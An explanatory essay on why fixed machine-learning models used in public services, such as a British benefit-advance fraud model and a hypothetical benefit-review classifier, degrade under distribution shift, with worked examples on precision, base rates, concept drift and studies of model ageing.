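# Why failures of deployed AI are hard to correct without new data, and the case for human oversight in public services

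## What stays fixed when a trained system enters public service

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, summarise documents, forecast demand and pick out cases for officials to examine. Many of these systems are built with machine learning. Developers run a program over past examples until it reproduces the patterns in them, and an agency then applies the trained program to new people. The examples stop at some date, but people's circumstances, the law and the economy keep changing. That gap produces failures nobody predicted, and it affects how much of a decision about a person an official should leave to a machine.

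The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* distinguishes older rule-based systems, in which people write every "if this, then that" rule by hand, from machine learning, which draws patterns from historical data in a process called training. Some people would not count rule-based systems as AI. Public administration often combines the two in one system, feeding a learned score into hand-written rules, so both matter here.

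### Where governments use such systems

The United States publishes an unusually detailed official count of its government's AI uses, which federal agencies must list every year. For 2025, the White House's budget office collected 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of these "high-impact", and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215. The total overstates how many are running. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 that agencies have deployed or piloted. The list also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

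Reports put one-year growth in disclosed US government AI uses at either 105% or nearly 70% because they start from different counts for 2024. The higher figure is based on a count of 1,757 uses, but the final 2024 inventory listed 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Even the lower figure partly reflects better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributes about 400 of the new entries to NASA, which said its increase from 18 uses to 425 came from a change in what it reports. The high-impact label is also unreliable, since it applies only where AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action, and agencies put 110 uses in a separate category after first presuming they were high-impact and then deciding they were not.

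The OECD finds that social security agencies already use AI for client support, back-office work and fraud detection. Another OECD paper (2025) describes governments as cautious and notes that they tend to start with small trials. Only 40% of the people the OECD surveyed across 27 countries thought using AI to help process benefit applications was good for users.

Britain has one well-documented example, a model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. Advances give claimants money before their first regular payment, and the department made 1.4 million of them, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. According to the National Audit Office, the department began using the model in May 2022. In July 2025 the department said it was its only machine learning model in live service at scale.

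### From past case files to daily use

The department withholds most technical details of that model, so an invented example is easier to follow. Suppose an agency pays a monthly benefit to people with low earnings. Some claims are wrong because of fraud or honest mistakes. Staff have time to check only a fraction of the claims, so the agency builds a benefit-review model to choose which ones they check.

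The system's developers collect 60,000 case files from 2021 to 2023. Each file holds facts about a claim (declared earnings, how much they vary from week to week, rent and household size) and an official's finding that the claim was correct or incorrect. Suppose, generously, that officials had checked every file. The developers set aside 10,000 files at random and use the other 50,000 as training data, the past examples used to set the model's parameters.

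A model of this kind is a formula, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. A simple version multiplies each fact *x* by a parameter *w*, adds the products to a starting value *b*, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training starts with arbitrary parameter values. The program computes a score for each training file and measures how far the scores are from the officials' findings (1 for incorrect, 0 for correct). It then adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats the process until further adjustments no longer shrink it. If claims with irregular earnings were more often incorrect from 2021 to 2023, other things equal, the parameter for irregular earnings ends up positive, which reflects the correlation in those years but not the reason for it.

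The developers then test the model on the 10,000 files they set aside. They also need a threshold, the score at or above which a claim goes to a member of staff. Training does not supply one, so managers choose it, usually taking into account how many reviews the staff can handle.

Deployment is the step from testing to use on real claims. For each new claim, the system assembles the claimant's case record, which is the information about that person it uses for the decision, and applies the formula to it. If the score reaches the threshold, the claim joins the review queue. The model is fixed in the sense that its parameters stay the same no matter how many claims it processes. They change only when the developers retrain it by deriving the parameters again from newer data.

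The British model works similarly. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a classifier that the department built on the outcomes of past advances. The classifier estimates the probability of fraud from live claim data. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, adds that requests scoring above a threshold go to staff for review. An employee approves or declines each request without seeing the score or knowing whether the referral came from the model or a random control sample. The model's parameters stay fixed until the department retrains it, which it does if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups.

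### How to count the errors

The test on the 10,000 files gives this result for the benefit-review model:

| | Claim incorrect | Claim correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 400 (true positives) | 950 (false positives) | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a correct claim that the model flagged for review, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that it did not flag. The base rate, the share of all claims that are incorrect, is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The model flags 80% of the incorrect claims (its recall) and 10% of the correct ones (its false positive rate).

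Precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually incorrect, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. About seven in ten people in the queue have done nothing wrong, even though the model catches most of the incorrect claims. Overall accuracy does not show this. The model classifies 89.5% of the files correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify about 95% correctly.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the model might flag 250 incorrect claims and 285 correct ones. Precision would rise to 47%, but the model would miss 250 incorrect claims, up from 100.

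Precision also depends on the base rate, which is outside the model altogether. With base rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If the base rate halves to 2.5% while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the model flags 200 incorrect claims and 975 correct ones, and precision falls to 17%. Base rates also change over time. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that overpayments on Universal Credit fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in one year. They fell to 8.5% in the year ending 2026, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). These figures are shares of spending, not claims, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they show how much can change between one training run and the next.

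Real agencies seldom have a complete table. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British model, reports that from April 2024 to March 2025 the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests. That figure is roughly the model's precision divided by the base rate, so it fits a precision of 29% with a base rate of 10% as well as it fits 2.9% with 1%. The department sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to watch for false negatives. But its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and infers the level from wider statistics. The resulting estimate for fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 ranges from £0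 to £60 million.

A single overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be right, where "right" means that an employee refused the payment. The department concluded that for such groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it. It was satisfied with the results for couples because, compared with single claimants, they were referred less often (0.83 times) and their referrals were also less often right. But those referrals were right only 0.24 times as often, a worse relative precision than that of the 55-to-65 group, so checking only that both ratios are on the same side of 1 is a weak test. The direct harm to an honest claimant was modest in this case, with a median delay of one day.

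### Three things that can go out of date

A system like this relies on its training data, the case records and the rules written into the software. Each goes out of date separately, and an agency can update any one of them and leave the others stale. People often say that such a system "needs newer data" without distinguishing between the three.

Suppose the agency retrains the benefit-review model on files from 2025. One claimant lost her second job in March, but the employment register that supplies her case record still lists it. Retraining doesn't correct her record, so the retrained model computes a high score from wages she no longer receives. Stale records are likely wherever agencies don't share data well, and the OECD reports that on average only 63% of public institutions in its member countries are connected to their national data-exchange system.

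Suppose instead that the agency fixes the register, so that every record is correct to the day, but keeps the old parameters. In 2025 the delivery companies in its area switch from monthly to daily pay. Thousands of honest couriers now have irregular earnings, and their records show this accurately, but the parameter from 2021 to 2023 still raises their scores. The British department had a milder version of this mismatch between current data and old parameters, since its model took in live claim data throughout the year before the department decided to retrain it.

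The remaining part of the system is its rules. Suppose the legislature raises the earnings limit for the benefit from 800 to 1,000 a month, and programmers change the number in the payment software the same day. The officials' findings in the training data date from the old limit, when a claim from someone earning 900 counted as incorrect, so the model keeps giving such claims high scores. The reverse also happens when the agency retrains the model and refreshes every record but leaves 800 in the payment software. The system then refuses a claimant who earns 900, however low her score.

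### What counts as an unexpected outcome

From here on, an unexpected outcome means a harm that the developer's tests did not predict. In the couriers' case, for example, the test predicted that the model would wrongly flag about 10% of correct claims. It did not predict that most of the couriers in one area would end up in the review queue together, because daily pay was rare in the files.

The term does not cover the 950 false positives in the table. They may be a serious injustice, but the developers knew the error rate before release and the managers accepted it. The term also excludes design faults present from the first day, such as software that counts a couple's rent twice. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because a fault like that can surprise everyone too. But a careful reader of the software could have found the rent error before the first claim arrived, and programmers can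 repair it without learning anything new about claimants. The term also excludes the effects of deliberate policy. If a minister orders a lower threshold to get more reviews, the government has chosen the extra burden on honest claimants.

It can be hard to tell which of these categories a real case belongs to. The model did worse on older claimants than the department expected, which looks like an unexpected outcome, but the department's published assessment does not establish whether the problem grew after release or was there from the start.

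The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns that changes in inputs, in the context of use or in outside conditions "can introduce unforeseen risks". It asks teams to score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and to multiply the two scores. Teams can only score risks that somebody has thought of, which is presumably why the toolkit also tells them to keep looking for new ones after release.

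Two claims about unexpected outcomes need examining. The first is that they are hard to correct without new data. The agency, for instance, cannot tell from the 2021 to 2023 files which of the couriers' claims are correct. The second is that public bodies should therefore keep human control, meaning people with the information, time and authority to question, change or stop what a system does. This does not follow from the first claim alone, because an official reviewing the flags of a hard-to-repair model may not notice what has gone wrong. The case for human control also needs evidence that officials can notice such failures.

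## Distribution shift and what it does to a fixed model

The developers of the benefit-review model tested it on 10,000 files from the same years as its training data. The result indicates how well the model will do on later claims only if those claims resemble the test files. To state this assumption precisely, let X be the facts in a claimant's record, and let Y be the correct answer about the claim (1 if the claim is incorrect, 0 if it is correct). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability that a randomly chosen claim has a particular record and a particular answer. Developers assume that the training files and all future claims are independent draws from the same P(X,Y).

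Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), differs between a model's training data and the claims it handles in use. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that the two distributions rarely match in practice, because real data change over time. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) attributes shift to economic cycles, regulatory intervention, demographic change and the effects of the model's own decisions, all of which are routine for a benefit agency.

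### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution can be split into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of records the agency receives, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a claim with a given record is incorrect. P(Y) is the base rate of incorrect claims. P(X|Y) is the mix of records among incorrect claims and among correct ones.

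In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (the covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. An influx of new claimants can cause it. Suppose 10% of correct claims in the files came from self-employed people, and the model wrongly flagged 25% of those and 8.3% of the rest, for an overall false positive rate of 10%. The legislature then opens the benefit to more self-employed people, and their share of correct claims rises to 40%. The overall false positive rate rises to 15%, although the rate within each group is unchanged.

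In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A recession might cause this if many people lose their jobs and file correct claims, lowering the share of incorrect ones. But it is pure label shift only if the new correct claims look like the old ones in earnings, rent and everything else in the record, and claims from people who have just lost well-paid jobs probably don't. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, concede that an unchanged P(X|Y) is hard to achieve or verify in practice.

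In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same record now has a different correct answer. A change in the law is the clearest cause. In the earlier example, raising the earnings limit made a claim from someone earning 900 correct, although nothing in her record had changed.

Researchers don't use these names consistently. González and colleagues found eight names for label shift alone, and some authors use "concept drift" for any change over time.

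A common way to choose between the assumptions is to ask whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) says label shift suits the reverse case, such as a disease that causes symptoms. This test helps less with benefit claims, where causation runs both ways. Fluctuating pay leads honest people to misreport their earnings, so the input causes the error. But when someone hides a second job, the error causes the input, because it makes their declared earnings too low.

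### How precision falls while the model stays the same

Developers often train a model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because otherwise it would have few positive cases to learn from. Lipton and colleagues point out that this is common for image classifiers, even though real cases are rarely so evenly split. Suppose the developers of the benefit-review model had done the same, so that half of their training and test files were incorrect claims. As before, the model catches 80% of incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones.

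| Per 10,000 claims | Incorrect | Correct | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files, base rate 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| Real claims, base rate 7% | 700 | 9,300 | 560 | 930 | 38% |
| The same claims under a new rule | 400 | 9,600 | 320 | 1,170 | 21% |

The fall in precision from 89% to 38% is due to label shift. The table keeps the 80% and 10% rates fixed when the base rate changes, which Lipton and colleagues prove is right under pure label shift. A fixed model's output depends only on the record, so if incorrect and correct claims each look the way they always did, the same share of each scores above the threshold, however many there are. The two rates therefore carry over from the test to real use, but precision does not. A manager who had seen only the 89% would be badly misled on the first day of use, before anything in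 the outside world had changed.

Concept drift causes the fall from 38% to 21%. A new rule makes 300 of the 700 incorrect claims correct. The model had flagged 80% of those 300, or 240 claims. It still flags them because their records have not changed, but those flags are now wrong. The total number of flags stays at 1,490, so someone who watched only the length of the review queue would not notice the change.

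The rule change also lowers the base rate from 7% to 4%, but that explains only part of the drop in precision. If the base rate had fallen to 4% by label shift alone, the model would have flagged 320 claims rightly and 960 wrongly, for a precision of 25%. The rest of the drop comes from the claims the new rule made correct. They look like incorrect claims, so the model flags 80% of them, compared with 10% of other correct claims. This raises the false positive rate from 10% to 12.2%, which can't happen under pure label shift.

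The assumption that the model had flagged exactly 80% of the 300 is convenient but not very realistic. A rule change usually affects one type of claim, and a model may be unusually good or bad at catching that type. If the model had flagged 95% of the 300, precision would fall to 18% and recall would fall from 80% to 69%, because the claims it caught most reliably would no longer count.

### Shift that a system causes itself

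Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it forecasts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary learning theory looks for the parameters, written θ, that give the smallest average error on one fixed distribution D. In the performative setting each choice of parameters produces its own distribution D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

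PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a record together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the prediction's error. The parameters appear twice in the formula because they determine the predictions and also affect the cases being predicted. Before release, developers have no data from D(θ), because their test data were collected under an older system or no system at all.

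The paper works through the example of a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to the bank. Suppose that, without any forecasts, 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another equally large group would default. Suppose also that for every 10 points the bank's forecast is above or below 50%, the actual default rate moves 2 points in the same direction. A model trained on old data forecasts 60% for the riskier group, the bank raises its interest rate, and 62% default. The bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 62%, and then 62.4% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both converge to 62.5%.

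Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. An accuracy check at that point would find nothing wrong, even though 2.5 in every 100 people in the riskier group default because of the forecast.

The model with the lowest average squared error in this example is even more extreme. It forecasts that 66.7% of the riskier group will default, and 63.3% then do. The forecast is too high, but outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%, and this reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. So a developer who only minimized error would prefer a model that does more harm to the riskier borrowers.

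The paper proves that retraining converges in this way when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the parameters. Without those conditions, it may never converge. The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever the bank uses it. This leaves out shifts caused by recessions and new laws, so the framework can't fully account for shift in public services.

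People also adapt to a system deliberately, which the paper treats as a special case of distribution shift. If claimants learn that irregular earnings lead to a review, those who can arrange steadier pay will do so, whether they are honest or not. The claimants who still have irregular earnings are then mostly people who can't control when they get paid, and the old link between irregular earnings and incorrect claims no longer holds.

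How often this matters is less clear. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too strong, since a score that nobody acts on or knows about changes nothing. The British model for benefit advances is probably a weak example, because its reviews typically delay honest claimants only briefly and the department's secrecy about it gives people little to adapt to. A system that stopped payments for months would be a stronger one.

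### Features that predict well only in the training years

Shift harms some models more than others, depending on which features they rely on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so any method that looked for the best score on similar images would have used it. But a system meant to help with diagnosis is used on images that no doctor has marked yet.

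Holzinger and Colletti found a similar tension over time. They trained models on yearbook portraits, product reviews and research abstracts, then tested them on data from later periods. Models that picked up on narrow, highly predictive details were the most accurate within their own period, but those details often changed the most, and the same models got worse fastest. Benefit records are a different kind of data, so this result is only suggestive for an agency.

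The skin-lesion network failed because it had to use the ink to get the best score on the training images. D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on a different failure, in which the training data don't favour the misleading feature over a sound one. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. Which one it returns is more or less arbitrary, and may depend, for instance, on the random numbers it started from. These models can perform very differently after a shift.

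Suppose that in the 2021 to 2023 files, claimants with irregular earnings nearly always worked for employers who filed their payroll reports late. A model that relies on irregular earnings and a model that relies on late reports would then get almost the same test results. Later, the delivery companies switch to daily pay but file their reports on time. The model that relies on irregular earnings sends thousands of honest couriers to review, and the other doesn't. The developers could not have known from their test which model they had.

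Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions, as an epidemic model shows. In the early weeks of an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately, however carefully the model is fitted. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. In the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

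The paper's largest test on administrative records used the files of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs from 2011 to 2015. The researchers trained 15 neural networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using three designs with five random starting points each. On ordinary test data, the networks performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers then imitated a hospital with different routines by moving events in the test records to other times of day and removing blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

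Performance got worse and varied more across the 15 networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point mostly changed their decisions at different times and for different patients. The alteration was artificial, and the time of day does carry some real medical information, since kidney function varies over the day. But a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the networks had not needed that information.

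Simple models have the problem too. The same team built 1,000 linear formulas, similar to the one in the benefit-review model, to predict eye pressure from genetic data. All of them did about equally well on British participants. Their ranking on British participants was only weakly correlated with their ranking on non-British ones (0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The paper proposes testing for the particular behaviour an application needs and rejecting models that lack it. According to the paper, this should reduce accuracy little or not at all. Such testing works for shifts that someone has thought of, so an agency that had foreseen the switch to daily pay could have tested for it.

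### Cases that do not fit one category

The three definitions overlap. Label shift nearly always changes P(Y|X) as well. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in a normal month but much stronger evidence during an outbreak, even though the symptoms of pneumonia stay the same. In the worked example, the probability that a flagged claim was incorrect likewise fell from 89% to 38% before anyone changed the rules. Holzinger and Colletti define concept drift as any change in P(Y|X), so nearly every label shift is also concept drift under their definition. González and colleagues avoid most of this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change too.

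A definition of distribution shift is more useful to an agency if it distinguishes what has changed. If only the base rate of incorrect claims has changed, the agency can correct the model's scores once it knows the new rate. But if the rules have changed what counts as an incorrect claim, the agency needs to know which claims are affected.

The type of event doesn't determine the type of shift either. The recession above was an example of label shift, but *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy, along with a change in loan policy, as a standard example of concept shift. A recession causes label shift if it only changes how many borrowers default, and concept shift if it also changes which borrowers do.

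The couriers on daily pay are harder to classify. The agency receives more records with irregular earnings, as it would under covariate shift, but this is concept drift because P(Y|X) has also changed. Such a record used to point to an incorrect claim and now usually belongs to an honest courier. Neither the law nor the couriers' honesty has changed, but the record has no field for how often people get paid. If it had one, and the files had contained enough people on daily pay, the same event would be covariate shift. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift therefore depends partly on which information the agency chose to record.

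The scheme also fails for a wholly new group of claimants. Suppose the benefit opens to asylum seekers, and none of the 50,000 training files contains a record remotely like theirs. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that P(Y|X) is undefined for records that have zero probability in the training data. The question of whether it has changed for these people therefore has no answer. The model still gives each of them a score, because its formula can be calculated for any numbers.

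The definitions of distribution shift compare one distribution with another, regardless of how quickly the change happened. A sudden shock such as a pandemic usually involves several shifts at once. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) reports that after new diagnosis codes were introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, the mix of codes and the relationships between them changed, and hospital models trained on earlier records got worse from 2020 onwards. For a benefit agency, a pandemic could bring new kinds of claimants, a different base rate and emergency rules within the same month. Each change would need a different correction, but the agency would see only their combined effect.

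Recoding a database field can change a model's scores without any change in the claimants. Suppose the employment register starts to store weekly earnings in the field that used to hold monthly earnings. Someone who earns 1,000 a month now appears with about 230, and the model scores her as though she were nearly destitute. This is formally concept drift, because a record showing 230 now belongs to a different sort of person and P(Y|X) has changed with it. The covariate shift label that González and colleagues give a damaged sensor therefore doesn't fit here. A programmer who knows about the conversion error can fix it in an afternoon without new findings on any claim. Poddar and colleagues sensibly list changes in how data are recorded separately from dataset shift and assign monitoring them to the engineer who runs the system.

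Moving a system to another city produces a shift even if no time passes. The mix of claimants will differ, which the agency can see in the records. But neither city records whether landlords usually include heating in the rent or how local employers report wages, so the same record can mean different things in the two places. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such missing variables make changes in P(Y|X) prevalent in tables of facts about people, whereas changes in P(X) are the usual problem in image recognition because people label a picture of a dog consistently wherever they see it. The paper studies these changes in 7,650 pairs of places from three datasets, and warns that data from the original place may provide little insight into the new one. If the benefit-review model did badly in its second city, the files from the first would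 not show whether the cause was the rents, the wage reports or some other unrecorded factor.

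## How fast fixed models get worse

A model moved to another city can fail on its first day, but if it stays in the same place, its training data usually remain useful for some time. Several research teams have tried to measure how long. Most train models on old records and test them on later ones, and only a few have followed systems in live use.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments on 32 datasets. These covered the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the next day's prices for 11 shares. The researchers tried four standard types of model, from a linear formula to a neural network, on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

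In each simulation, the program picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. The gap between the two dates is the model's age. The team ran 20,000 of these simulations and compared the error at each age with the error at the time of training:

relative error at age *d* = (mean squared error at age *d*) / (mean squared error at training time)

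A value of 1 means the squared error has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. The team used only pairs in which the model predicted well at first, and only datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity the model had to predict. Even so, models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs, or about 116 of the 128.

The decline took several forms. Often the error grew no faster than linearly, and sometimes it fell again for a while. In other pairs of model and dataset, it rose sharply after a long stable period. On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then began to fail, while the linear formula stayed accurate for several years. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between the best and worst results widened, so a manager who watched only the average would have missed the change. Some errors also rose and fell over a yearly cycle,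 even for clinic waits and flight delays, where the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern, so a check at a low point in the cycle could miss a model's decline.

The results of Vela and colleagues support the claim that the same change in the data can make one model much worse and barely affect another. They also conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. That conclusion is too strong in the terms of the previous section, because a fixed model has the same expected error on any two sets of cases drawn from the same P(X,Y), however many years apart they are. A lasting rise in error therefore means that the joint distribution has changed. The team screened out abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but its relation to the inputs could still have changed without being visible in a chart.

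The 91% figure describes the 128 pairs that the researchers put together for an experiment, not systems in use, so the common summary "91% of AI models get worse over time" is wrong. Flights and share prices supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and a different selection would have given a different percentage. The figure also doesn't measure severity, because it counts slow declines and sudden, severe ones alike. None of the data come from welfare or criminal justice. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, similarly warns that the 91% does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

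### Good models that decline quickly

Holzinger and Colletti, whose most accurate models often got worse fastest, arranged their results in what they call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model trained on all the data up to some year, and each column is a year on which they tested it. With invented figures for the benefit-review model, a small matrix might look like this:

| Share of claims classified correctly | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
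|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on files up to 2021 | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Trained on files up to 2022 | 89% | 90% | 84% |
| Trained on files up to 2023 | 89% | 89% | 90% |

The diagonal gives each model's result on unseen files from the last year of its training period, and the cells to the right of the diagonal give its results on the future. If M(i,j) is the result of a model trained up to year *i* and tested on year *j*, then

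decay = average of M(i,i) − average of M(i,j) over all cells with j later than i

Here the diagonal averages 90% and the three future cells average 84%, so the decay is 6 points.

The researchers filled in such matrices for their three tasks: telling male from female pupils in 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting the star ratings in a sample of 300,000 online product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and assigning research papers from 2000 to 2025 to seven subject areas.

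Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate models on portraits from the training period. The two larger ones classified nearly 93% of those portraits correctly and about 79% of portraits from later years, a loss of almost 14 points. The smallest of the plain networks, whose design doesn't take into account which pixels are near each other, lost only 7 points.

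But that plain network's accuracy fell from about 69% to 62%, so it still ended far less accurate than the convolutional networks, which declined more steeply. The same was true of the reviews. Networks that read the text word by word had the lowest error at the start, and their error grew the most, by up to 0.128 on the study's scale. They still finished with a lower error, about 0.80 to 0.82, than simple models that ignored word order, which finished at 0.83 to 0.85. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider how long a model will run between retrainings and not to choose on initial accuracy alone. That is reasonable for very long gaps, since all the models tested on the portraits eventually became little better than guessing. For an agency that retrains every few years, though, the model that declines faster may well be the better choice throughout.

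The decay figures are also not yearly rates. The 14-point loss on the portraits is an average over every gap in the matrix, from one year to about a century. The result depends heavily on when training stopped. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost an average of 16.7 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3 points, perhaps because the later portraits were easier to classify.

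A model that declines slowly on one task can decline quickly on another. DeBERTa-v3 declined more slowly than any other model on the reviews but was one of the two fastest decliners on the research papers. Other developers had already trained this language model on general text, and the researchers added a small classifier without changing the model itself. Performance on the research papers was measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models lost about 0.03 on later papers, and DeBERTa-v3 lost 0.065.

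### Measurements from hospitals

Medicine offers more relevant evidence on decisions about people than portraits and product reviews do, because hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients whether or not a model flagged them.

The Veterans Health Administration, the health service for former members of the US armed forces, scores more than five million patients on their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. It uses a formula of the same type as the benefit-review model, with parameters learned from 2016 records. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original parameters to each year's records and flagged the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Of the patients flagged in 2016, 18.3% died or entered hospital, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. This drop meant about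 18,000 more false positives.

Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, and the AUC was also stable. The main change was in the base rate, as the share of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always flags the top tenth of patients, so when fewer people fall ill, more of those flagged stay well. In 2016 the score flagged 48.4% of the patients who later had one of these outcomes. If it had flagged the same share in 2020, precision would have been 14.4%, almost the figure that Kolla and colleagues observed. Kolla and colleagues also point to changes in inputs such as clinic visits and blood tests. But when they removed the suspect inputs and retrained the formula on the 2016 records, the decline was no smaller, which fits the base-rate explanation.

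The timing of the decline is less clear than the paper suggests. It finds no significant decline from 2016 to 2018 and associates the later drop with the pandemic. In its yearly figures, precision was 18.5% for the scores of December 2018, 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.3% for December 2020. The largest drop came between 2018 and 2019, which neither of the paper's two shorter comparison periods covers. The pandemic can probably explain only part of that drop, because the 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, just as it was reaching American hospitals.

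In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in live clinical use for 18 to 24 months, with their parameters and thresholds fixed. Kopanitsa tracked the AUC and calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means high scores are too high and low scores are too low.

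| System | AUC before release | AUC in first 6 months | AUC later | Slope before release | Slope in first 6 months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

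In the first two systems, calibration worsened within months while the AUC barely changed. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same risk. This matters for any service that acts on a fixed threshold, as the benefit agency does, because the number of people above the threshold can change even if their order doesn't.

Kopanitsa also found that calibration fell as missing and late inputs rose, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. Changes in the age or sex of patients mattered much less. If the link with missing and late inputs is causal, part of the decline came from incomplete case records rather than old parameters, and retraining alone would have been the wrong repair. The study has a single author and doesn't identify the systems, so other researchers can't easily check it.

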